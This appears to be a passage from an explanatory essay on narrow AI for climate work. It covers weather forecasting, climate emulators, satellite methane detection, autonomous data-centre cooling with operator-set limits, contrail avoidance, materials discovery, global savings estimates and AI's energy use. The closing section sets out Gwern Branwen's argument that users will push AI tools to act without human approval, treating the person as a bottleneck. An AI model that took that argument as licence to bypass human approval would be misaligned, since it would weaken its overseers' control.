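AIFS went into daily operation in February 2025, and a version that produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, followed in July. On 12 May 2026, a second version of both began to forecast ocean waves and snow cover as well (ECMWF 2026). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS makes errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physics model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model, but it tends to underestimate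 their strength. Its grid is also coarser, at 31 kilometres compared with 9. An ECMWF scorecard shows the learned ensemble beating the physics ensemble by up to 25 per cent but doing worse high in the atmosphere, where the training objective gives errors little weight.

Some of these weaknesses are shrinking. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its WeatherNext model had predicted both the strength and the tracks of cyclones with record accuracy, and that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a successor that learns directly from satellite images and weather stations. It issues a new forecast every hour, maps temperature on a 5-kilometre grid, and predicts wind at about the height of a turbine. Google now uses it in Search and Maps.

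For a long time, the main objection to learned weather models was that they underestimated record-breaking events, as several studies had found. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, trace much of that finding to an unfair comparison. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 degrees or a record 40. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 35, and so will never forecast the record. A single run of a physics model follows one possible course of the weather and will sometimes reach 40.

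The fairer test is to compare ensembles. Wessel and colleagues did this for temperatures over land throughout 2022, counting as a record anything above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. One of their measures was the Brier score:

B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if not. In forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent lower (better) than the IFS ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

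Weather services usually correct a physics model's output statistically before they use it, and the corrected IFS ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2. But it did so by predicting about 1.4 records for each one that occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. The result covers only heat in a single year, so it does not show how well learned models handle floods or windstorms.

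AI weather forecasting still requires a good deal of human work. AIFS needs a starting analysis from the physics-based system, and when ECMWF upgraded that system in May 2026, it had to retrain AIFS to match. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* acknowledges some loss of skill, mostly in the Arctic. National weather services decide when to issue a warning, and Google's announcement refers readers to them for official warnings. The emissions benefit depends on grid operators, who can keep less fossil-fuel plant in reserve if they trust a forecast of wind and sunshine.

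### From weather to climate

A weather model can learn from thousands of past days that resemble tomorrow, but a projection for 2070 concerns an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any in the record, and nobody can check it for decades. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office and William Collins of the University of East Anglia both identify this as the central difficulty.

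The international AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests how well learned models of the atmosphere perform. These models, called emulators, reproduce the atmosphere's behaviour when given the temperature of the sea surface. Under the rules in *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), developers run their models with observed sea temperatures, then again with every part of the ocean 2 or 4 degrees warmer. No observations exist for the warmer oceans, but physics-based models give a plausible range of results.

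In *AI and climate modeling update*, posted on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate in November 2026, Gavin (2026) reports that the emulators work well on the short-term forecasts they were built for, but that their responses to a warmer ocean are "very diverse and mostly unreliable". He explains that emulators learn correlations, and that their predictions rely on those correlations lasting. In most weather records, for example, the best simple guess is that conditions will stay much as they are. An emulator that has learned this rule may simulate hardly any warming in the atmosphere when the ocean below suddenly warms, whereas a physics-based model would show the atmosphere warming too.

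The problem also appears when emulators simulate the past, where they should perform best. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) compares their trends for 1981 to 2014 with the observed record. The best emulators reproduced the warming over land about as well as physics-based models, but others produced little warming, and the spread among emulators was two to six times as wide as among physics-based models. The emulators also underestimated regional changes in atmospheric circulation that were in their own training data.

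A good match with the past is weak evidence that an emulator can project the future. Most of the emulators correctly reproduced the cooling of the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone cause that cooling, but the emulators received no information about either gas, so they cannot show what would happen if emissions fell. Another emulator reproduced a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator, but only for the years it had trained on.

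Emulators are more dependable as fast copies of a physics-based climate model, because researchers can run the original to check them. Gavin lists successful uses, including tuning models, filling in scenarios between those already simulated, and running much larger ensembles. McNeall also favours this approach, which could make information about climate risks much cheaper to produce.

Progress has been slower on hybrid models, which keep the physical equations but use machine learning for particular processes. Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language that is hard to connect to modern AI software, and the learned components sometimes give nonsensical results. Gavin is more excited about general-purpose agents that translate old climate code. One proposal for improving emulators is to train them on physics-based simulations with abrupt, almost random changes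 in ocean temperature, so that the network has to distinguish causes from correlations. For now, Gavin says, no emulator is a real climate model, since none responds to carbon dioxide. Scientists still have to build and run the physics-based models, choose the scenarios, and judge when an emulator is being used outside the range of its training data.

### Finding methane leaks from space

Methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but lasts only about a decade in the air, so stopping a large leak has a quick effect. The repair can be as simple as replacing a valve, but leaks used to be hard to find. Since 2023 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which searches satellite images for leaks and notifies governments and companies free of charge.

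*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of the system that uses imaging spectrometers. These instruments photograph the ground in many narrow bands of colour, including infrared bands that methane absorbs. A filter compares the light from each pixel with methane's absorption pattern and maps where there seems to be extra gas. Some minerals and surfaces can produce a similar signal, so the map contains many false plumes. A neural network then takes the map and an ordinary colour image and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a real plume.

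The researchers trained the network mainly on 3,806 leaks that UNEP's analysts had already confirmed in images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. It did well on small images centred on a leak but raised many false alarms on full satellite scenes, because most of its training images came from places with oil and gas equipment and too few showed cities, rivers and mountains. Combining five separately trained networks moderated many of the overconfident predictions.

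In a test on 83 full scenes from EnMAP, a German satellite, marking every strong methane signal as a plume caught 116 of 137 real plumes but raised 20,264 false alarms. The five networks, which had trained only on EMIT images, caught only 102 plumes but raised 1,302 false alarms, few enough for a small team to realistically check.

Analysts check each candidate against the wind direction, maps of pipelines and wells, and images from other days. They keep or redraw the real plumes and delete the rest with one click. At least two analysts verify each detection, and a third must agree before UNEP notifies anyone. The researchers chose not to give the network the location of each image. Including locations would have slightly reduced false alarms, but the network might have memorised known leaks and overlooked new ones.

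In its first 11 months the system processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks with its help, and UNEP sent 834 notifications. In one case wind had blown out a flare at an oil field in Libya, so unburned gas was escaping. The system detected the plume and the operator relit the flare. Růžička and colleagues also ran the networks on older images from Argentina, Oman and Azerbaijan, where operators had made repairs after earlier alerts. The results agreed with the operators' reports, so the system can also help check whether a repair worked.

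This kind of monitoring is a public good because one country can use the information without leaving less for others. UNEP has published the training images, code and trained networks. The networks are small and cheap to run. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets the analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data, and it had flagged 80 to 85 per cent of the confirmed leaks before an expert looked.

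UNRIC, a United Nations information centre, also credits the programme with a climate benefit comparable to removing the annual emissions of almost 24 million petrol cars. Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* reports that the 41 sources that stopped after alerts had already released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane. Multiplying that by 80 gives the equivalent of 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or four tonnes for each of 24 million cars, which is about what an ordinary car emits in a year. The comparison therefore seems to count gas that escaped before the repairs. The true benefit is the gas that would have leaked afterwards, which nobody can measure directly.

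Most alerts lead to nothing. Only about 12 per cent received any response in 2025, according to the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments from the International Energy Agency. UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) gives 13 per cent and adds that only ten countries deal with 80 per cent of their major leaks, the level that UNEP wants countries to reach by 2030. The IEA's guide sets out what has to happen after an alert:

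1. An official takes charge of the alert and decides how urgent it is.
2. The official notifies the company that probably runs the site.
3. The company finds the source and repairs it, or plans a repair.
4. The official checks the company's response.
5. The government records the event and reports back to UNEP.

The guide allows 30 days for all this in the most urgent cases and 90 days in the least urgent. It also advises governments to give the responsible officials legal power to demand a response, a power that an alert alone does not give them.

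Better detection will not close this gap. In *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026), Riley Duren of the nonprofit Carbon Mapper says, "It's not a visibility challenge anymore." His organisation sent 460 notices to companies in 13 American states in 2026, and about half replied. Many states lack the staff to follow up, and states differ in how they reward or punish companies. In October 2026 President Trump announced that he was ending federal methane rules, and the European Parliament voted to postpone the European Union's rules by three years.

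### Cooling data centres

Unlike a forecast or an alert, a control system can change a machine's settings. The best-known example is in Google's data centres, where the designers moved from advice to direct control in two stages. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. The cooling machines affect one another, and their best settings change with the weather and the servers' workload.

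DeepMind described the first stage in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Engineers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a standard measure of efficiency:

power usage effectiveness = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computers

Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject settings likely to push the plant outside its limits. It then recommended settings to the operators. Cooling energy fell by 40 per cent in the test. The building's total energy use fell by much less, because cooling is only part of the overhead and the overhead is only part of the total. DeepMind reported a 15 per cent fall in overhead. In a building with a ratio of 1.12, that would lower total energy use by less than 2 per cent.

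The operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how Google let the software apply its own settings. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings, and chose the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Savings on cooling rose from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over several months as the system gathered data.

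The software discarded actions whose results it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked each chosen action again before carrying it out. Operators could end the software's control at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules would take over. Operators also set narrower limits than the equipment required, giving up some of the savings for reliability. Instead of approving each setting, people now chose the limits, maintained the sensors and decided when to switch the system off.

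Google measured its savings against the past performance of its own buildings, so other changes could account for some of the savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from tests of similar methods at two other sites. These lower figures are a safer guide to what an ordinary building might save.

### Steering aircraft around contrails

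Contrails, the thin clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air, can trap heat, especially at night. A small share of flights causes most of this warming, and a modest change of altitude can avoid it. Sankar, Dean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe (*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, 2026).

A neural network trained on satellite images of contrails used weather forecasts to predict where new ones would form. The researchers multiplied its probabilities by an estimate of the warming that contrails cause at that place, season and time of day. The airline's planning software then looked for the route with the lowest total:

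cost = fuel + delays and other charges + $50 × W

W is the predicted warming from contrails, expressed in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The software would therefore avoid a contrail only when that cost less than $50 a tonne.

The trial ran for 17 weeks from January 2025 and covered 28 pairs of cities. Every two to three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair to treatment or control. If a treatment flight was likely to cause more than ten tonnes of warming, its dispatcher (who plans the flight with the pilots) saw a contrail-avoiding plan beside the normal ones and could choose freely. For control flights, dispatchers saw only the normal plans. An automated system then matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights. The reductions below are relative to 1,172 control flights and are adjusted for aircraft type.

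| Flights in the treatment group | Number | Fall in contrails | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1–20.3% |
| Dispatcher chose the contrail plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7–46.0% |
| Crew also flew the plan as intended | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1–75.3% |

Random assignment guards against bias only in the figure for all 1,232 flights. The figure for the 112 flights could be biased, for example because dispatchers chose the avoiding plan less often when they were busy, and bad weather can both keep them busy and affect contrails. To check, Sankar and colleagues compared the routes those 112 flights took with the routes the software would otherwise have planned. The expected reduction by this measure was 49 per cent, so avoidance works when crews carry it out.

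The 11.6 per cent figure is uncertain. If only the 190 flights with a contrail plan flew differently, a 29.5 per cent reduction among them would lower the whole group's average by about 4.5 per cent. Chance or differences between routes may account for the rest, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for that. The trial found no significant increase in fuel use on the flights that avoided contrails; extra fuel would offset some of the benefit.

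Dispatchers had practical reasons for declining contrail plans. Some plans required the aircraft to descend and climb again mid-flight, which crews disliked. The software's usual features for following the standard routes across the Atlantic did not work with contrail plans. The screen showed the areas to avoid only from above, so dispatchers could not see why a plan changed altitude. In two or three cases they altered a plan and sent the aircraft through the contrail region. About half the plans dispatchers released were not flown as intended, and pilots had no display that explained the manoeuvres.

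WTOP, a Washington news station, reports that American Airlines has not yet made contrail avoidance routine. A larger British trial begins this winter. According to *Operation Blue Skies*, air traffic controllers will ask aircraft to change altitude over the eastern half of the North Atlantic on 20 to 40 days in each of two winters. That region accounts for about 5 per cent of the warming from contrails worldwide. Working through controllers avoids having to persuade each dispatcher, but the controllers will have to fit the changes around other traffic.

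### Searching for new materials

Better batteries, solar cells and catalysts depend on materials that nobody has yet made, and the number of possible compounds is far too large to test in a laboratory. Narrow AI can search through them quickly. The usual first test is whether a crystal would be stable:

ΔE = energy of the candidate − energy of the best mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms

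If ΔE is zero or less, the candidate has no tendency to break down into the others. Chemists can estimate these energies with a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a network, GNoME, to predict the result. Their software generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and the network picked the most promising. The researchers checked these with the full calculation and added the answers to the training data before the next round. They reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. About 380,000 of these remained stable when they were also compared with one another.

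Materials chemists questioned how many of these were discoveries. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined part of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that would make them impractical. GNoME's objective was stability, which a useful material needs but which is a poor guide to whether it conducts electricity or speeds up a reaction.

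A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California. Szymanski and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations gave each element its own fixed place in the crystal, while many real crystals are disordered, with two elements sharing the same places at random. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known. An automatic comparison of X-ray patterns can easily miss this difference, and here it led to known compounds being reported as new.

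Newer systems start from a desired property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft asked their model, MatterGen, for a crystal with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made one of the crystals it suggested and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals. Juelsholt (2025) argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data. The model still found a material close to the target, which is useful to an engineer who does not care whether the material is new, but the result is much weaker evidence that the model can invent one.

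Even a real discovery leaves most of the work to people. Chemists have to find a way to make the compound, confirm its structure and measure the property they want. Engineers then have to show that it lasts for years in a working device and that a factory can produce it at a reasonable price. A faster search helps most when good candidates are scarce, but GNoME's list alone contains far more than laboratories can test.

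## How much these tools can add up to

A contrail trial measures the saving on one airline's flights, and a cooling test measures the saving in one company's buildings. Analysts scale up these results to estimate what such tools could save worldwide. The total depends at least as much on how many people adopt a tool as on how well it works.

### Building a global estimate

In its simplest form the calculation is:

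net saving = E × s × (a₁ − a₀)

E is the energy used by all sites of one kind, and s is the share of its energy that a typical site saves by using the tool. a₁ is the share of sites that adopt the tool, and a₀ is the share that would have made the same saving without it. Subtracting a₀ corrects for additionality, so that only savings caused by the tool are counted.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a saving of around 10 per cent for software that optimises heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In a country whose offices use 100 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year for these purposes, a 10 per cent saving would be 10 TWh a year.

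- If every office saved 10 per cent, the country would save 10 TWh.
- Suppose only 40 per cent of offices have a control system that the software can work with, and half of those install it. Then a₁ is 20 per cent and the saving is 2 TWh.
- Suppose a quarter of the offices that install it would otherwise have fitted better conventional controls, with the same result. Then a₀ is 5 per cent, and the software is responsible for a saving of 1.5 TWh.

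A 10 per cent saving per building becomes a 1.5 per cent saving for the country. Errors in the factors also multiply. If the typical saving is really 5 per cent, and only a quarter of the suitable offices install the software, the total saving falls to less than 0.4 TWh.

Analysts who take s from published case studies will tend to set it too high, because companies usually try a tool first where it suits them and report the results that went well. DeepMind's first cooling test, for example, saved a share three to four times as large as later tests of similar methods did elsewhere. The hardest number to find is a₀, because nobody can observe the same office with and without the software. Random assignment solved that problem for one airline's flights, but analysts can't use it on the world economy. To convert energy savings into avoided emissions, analysts multiply again by the carbon released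 per unit of energy. That figure falls as grids become cleaner, so the same electricity saving will avoid less carbon in 2035 than it does today.

### The IEA's estimate

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if they were adopted throughout industry, transport and buildings. One exajoule is about 278 TWh. The saving would be about 3 per cent of the roughly 450 EJ the world uses each year. Industry would provide 8 EJ of it, mostly through many small adjustments to existing processes.

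The IEA's earlier report, *Energy and AI* (2025), estimates that wide use of AI in transport could save as much energy as 120 million cars consume, and that better control of buildings could save about 300 TWh of electricity. The IEA puts the potential cut in carbon dioxide emissions from these sectors at 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, or 4 per cent of the roughly 35,000 million tonnes that burning fuel released in 2024.

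These figures describe a potential that the IEA does not expect the world to reach on its present course. The agency sees "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption and warns that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. In the formula, it estimated E and s and assumed a high value for a₁. The estimate also leaves out any discoveries that AI might make in the meantime.

The IEA asked energy companies to name the greatest barrier to using AI and digital technology in their daily operations. The most common answer was a lack of digital skills among their staff. Other answers included limited knowledge of what AI could do, worries about data protection, high costs and resistance to change. The agency also reports that between 2018 and 2024 the proportion of AI professionals in utilities, oil, gas and mining was 40 per cent lower than in industries such as finance and education.

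Equipment is another barrier, because the software needs data and some machines record none. About 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of gas meters. Existing data are often held in old systems that cannot exchange them, and security rules can prevent grid operators from sharing them. Most successes so far have been individual projects. The survey covered energy companies, but most of the 13.5 EJ would have to come from factories, vehicles and buildings, whose owners may face different obstacles.

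### A larger estimate

In *Green and Intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern and colleagues at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the consultancy Systemiq give an estimate two to four times as large. AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, according to LSE's summary, *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases, such as methane, into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The estimate covers power, transport and food, which together produce about half of global emissions.

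The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The IEA estimates how much energy known tools could save in existing activities. Stern and colleagues also assume that AI will speed up the spread of cleaner products. Their clearest example is alternative proteins, foods that replace meat and other animal products. They expect an adoption rate of 8 to 14 per cent without extra help from AI, 18 to 33 per cent in an ambitious AI scenario, and 27 to 50 per cent in a highly ambitious one.

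This approach subtracts a baseline, as it should, but the saving is then the difference between two assumed rates of adoption. No experiment has measured how much AI changes what people eat. A reader who doubts that AI could more than double the uptake of meat substitutes would have to subtract much of the food saving from the total.

In the power sector, the researchers find that AI could raise the load factor of wind and solar plants (the share of their maximum output that they actually deliver) by as much as 20 per cent. Software can't increase the wind or sunlight at a site, but a gain of that size is plausible where grid operators now turn away a lot of renewable power, or where developers would otherwise choose poor sites. A well-placed and well-connected wind farm would gain much less.

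Stern told LSE that, without active public policy, companies may have weak commercial incentives to apply AI in these areas. Reaching the upper end of the range therefore depends on government action as well as on the technology.

### An audit of the claims

Global estimates draw on case studies, so their quality depends on the underlying evidence. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), Ketan Joshi, an analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies and public agencies, checked the evidence for 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report.

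He recorded the kind of AI and the kind of evidence behind each claim, using these rules:

- A claim is a public statement by an institution that an AI technology will bring a material net fall in emissions. He also included statements that AI makes a clean technology cheaper or more efficient.
- "Traditional" AI covers prediction, image analysis, and physical systems such as robots and self-driving cars. It also covers generative models with a narrow range of inputs and outputs, such as a chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel.
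- "Consumer generative" AI means large public tools such as ChatGPT.
- If a claim cites several sources, only the strongest counts.

By these rules, 150 of the claims concerned traditional AI. The other four came from a Microsoft guide published in 2023. Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, while 29 per cent cited corporate publications and 36 per cent cited nothing. The rest cited news media, other institutions or unpublished papers.

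Joshi traced some of the references to their sources. Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, as much as the European Union emits in a year. The figure appeared in *Fortune* magazine and in published papers, and Google was still using it in April 2025. It came from a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. The IEA's 2025 report cited a 5 per cent fuel saving across a cruise company's fleet, and the source was a website that named no human author.

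His other main example concerns additionality. Google's Solar API analyses images to map how much sun reaches each roof, which helps installers plan solar panels. Google estimated that American installations supported by the tool in 2024 would avoid about 6 million tonnes of emissions, some 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes from the tool's computing that year. The 6 million tonnes includes the benefit of panels that people would have installed without the tool. It also covers the panels' lifetime, whereas the computing figure covers one year.

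The tool may still be well worth running. If it was responsible for only 1 per cent of the avoided emissions, the benefit would be 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times the emissions from its computing in 2024. We cannot tell from Google's comparison whether the true share is 1 per cent, 50 per cent or nearly zero, and a global estimate that adds up many such figures has the same uncertainty.

Joshi's audit also has limits. The coalition of environmental groups that commissioned and published it includes Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S., Stand.earth and the Green Web Foundation, according to the foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). Half the audit's sources came from one company. Joshi left out a large academic survey of climate uses for machine learning because it did not claim a net benefit, and including it would probably have raised the share of claims with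 academic support. Technology companies have an interest in the matter too, and employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were among the reviewers of the IEA's 2026 report.

The coding also records whether a claim cites a source, not whether it is true. A claim without a reference can be correct, and a published paper may report only a simulation. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) calls 74 per cent of the claims "unproven", which includes every claim not backed by a published academic paper. A fairer conclusion is that companies and institutions have given the public little means of checking most of these claims.

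### The energy that AI uses

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 per cent of the world's electricity. These figures cover everything data centres do, including file storage and video streaming, but AI is the main source of growth. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and should triple by 2030.

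950 TWh is 3.4 EJ, about a quarter of the potential savings of 13.5 EJ. The IEA projects that electricity for data centres will cause around 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, also a quarter of the 1,400 million tonnes that AI could save that year. If the estimate of potential savings is right, achieving about a quarter of them would offset the emissions of every data centre.

That threshold is lower for AI alone, since data centres would exist without it. It would be higher if the calculation included emissions from making chips, constructing buildings and running backup generators. The savings are also less certain than the emissions, because companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on thousands of factories and building owners who have not yet decided to act. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*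 draws attention to the gap in speed between AI's growing energy use and the adoption of these tools.

AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would increase global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which is about as large as the potential saving.

### Small models and large ones

Joshi concludes that the benefits and the harms come from different technologies. If traditional AI provides nearly all the benefits and large generative models cause most of the growth in energy use, a company cannot use those benefits to justify that growth. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the research group Climate Change AI, has also argued that people can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses a lot of energy.

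The evidence on energy favors narrow AI. Joshi cites projections by the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. The IEA reports that models for a single domain, such as managing power grids or factories, typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general models.

The evidence on benefits is weaker than the count of 150 to 4 suggests. Joshi counts narrow generative models as traditional, along with 17 claims that were too vague to classify more precisely. Some of the systems he calls traditional, such as self-driving cars, are not small either. Because he examined documents from 2023 to 2025, his audit does not cover the contributions of newer general models, such as agents that translate old climate code.

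Small models also use methods developed for large ones. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, has improved predictions of how materials behave. Methods developed for generating images now help robots recognise objects. The IEA adds that energy companies increasingly use large language models to work with documents and data. A ban on large models would not disable a methane detector, but slower progress in general AI might also slow progress in some narrow tools.

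Some uses of large models consume little energy. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. A general model that answers farmers' short questions is therefore a low-energy tool, even though it is not a narrow one.

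The tools that already forecast wind, find leaks and adjust cooling use small models that are largely separate from the large ones. An electricity company can adopt all of these tools without supporting the construction of giant data centres. This limits the drawbacks of narrow AI but does not increase its benefits.

### Is the obstacle political?

Many people doubt that better tools address the real problem. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge. Friedman (2026), in *Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming*, quotes a similar argument from the chatbot Claude, that people have known for years roughly what it would take to meet the Paris climate targets and that better climate models mostly help them adapt.

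A newsletter and a chatbot conversation are weak evidence by themselves. The many methane alerts that governments and companies leave unanswered are stronger evidence.

The IEA estimates that remote sensors and AI could free as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing electricity transmission lines, more than the expected growth in data centre load to 2030. But in many countries a regulator lets a utility earn a fixed return on what it invests in equipment. If the return is 8 per cent, a new $100 million line earns the utility $8 million a year. Software that does the same job for $5 million earns at most $400,000, and nothing if the regulator treats it as a running cost. The utility therefore has a reason to build the line, however good the software is, until the regulator changes the rule.

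The IEA finds that AI could lower energy costs in heavy industry by 3 to 10 percentage points, with short payback periods, so a steelmaker could benefit without any change in policy. If such companies don't adopt it, the reason may be a shortage of skills or data rather than politics. Technology can also make clean products cheaper, which makes it easier for governments to require them. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could help investors judge risks in developing countries, where poor information makes clean energy projects look riskier and so raises the cost of financing them.

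Friedman's exchange also discussed using AI to find points of agreement in climate negotiations, and Aguirre similarly proposes modelling each party's incentives. Neither offers evidence that this has influenced a government. The political objection is therefore mostly right that narrow tools are not enough. They can increase the saving at each site, but laws, prices and institutions largely determine how many sites adopt them.

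### Waiting for general AI

Some people hope that artificial general intelligence will overcome these limits. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this hope to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and argues that nobody should count on it.

Hattiangadi and colleagues first address the expectation that AGI is close. Alan Chan and co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have predicted that AI systems will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that far more capable systems will soon follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that nobody can specify the steps to AGI. Progress could stall for lack of hardware or data, or because it needs a discovery about the nature of intelligence that nobody has made.

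They also cite a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8 degrees by the end of the century, and argue that even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe requires an 18 per cent cut in emissions before 2030. They add that the race to build AGI makes the task harder, because fossil fuels will supply most of the extra electricity it needs.

The argument about likelihood is the weakest of these. Unknown obstacles are a reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but not to call the expectation that it will come soon "baseless", as Hattiangadi and colleagues do. They do not deny Chan's starting point, that AI already does much of the work in AI research. Their claim about fossil fuels is also disputed. The IEA expects renewables to meet half of the global growth in data centres' electricity demand, with natural gas and nuclear power also contributing.

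The argument about time is much stronger, and it holds even if AGI is likely. If a general system designed an excellent battery in 2028, companies would still have to test it, build factories and sell it. A new transmission line can take four to eight years in a rich country. Most of the emissions cuts needed by 2030 must therefore come from technology that already exists.

People can accept this and still think general AI is worth building because they expect it to speed up clean technology. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) presents an investor's case for that view. The IEA's savings estimate leaves out new discoveries, which could matter more than efficiency. Energy technologies often take decades to develop, and according to the IEA, laboratories have made only 0.01 per cent of the possible materials for next-generation solar panels. The expected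 emissions of all data centres in 2035 equal about 1 per cent of what the world now releases by burning fuel, so a discovery that cut global emissions by slightly more than that would outweigh them.

It is less clear whether this requires general AI. The IEA describes an American laboratory where AI did the narrow task of predicting battery materials' properties 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations. One candidate material might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. A general system could add more by planning experiments and solving engineering problems, but the IEA notes that bringing a product to market is often harder than discovering it.

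Building general AI and waiting for it are also separate choices. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025) projects that AI will raise emissions in the near term, with a more promising outlook from 2035. A government that postponed cheap emissions cuts until then would lose almost a decade of savings.

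## Why users push narrow tools towards acting on their own

Google's data-centre operators found it too much trouble to approve cooling settings one at a time, so Google let the software apply them itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that users of AI tools will generally face pressure to do the same. He says an agent does more for its owner because nobody has to approve each step, and becomes more intelligent because it can choose what to learn from. If he is right, the tools that are easiest to control will lose out to less controllable ones.

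### The person as the slowest part

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the improved part originally took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole process. Suppose a program takes one minute to plan the output of a group of power stations, and an engineer takes another minute to approve the plan. Then p is 0.5. Making the program 10 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.8, and making it 100 times faster gives a factor of 1.98. Even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed, because the engineer would still take a minute to approve the plan.

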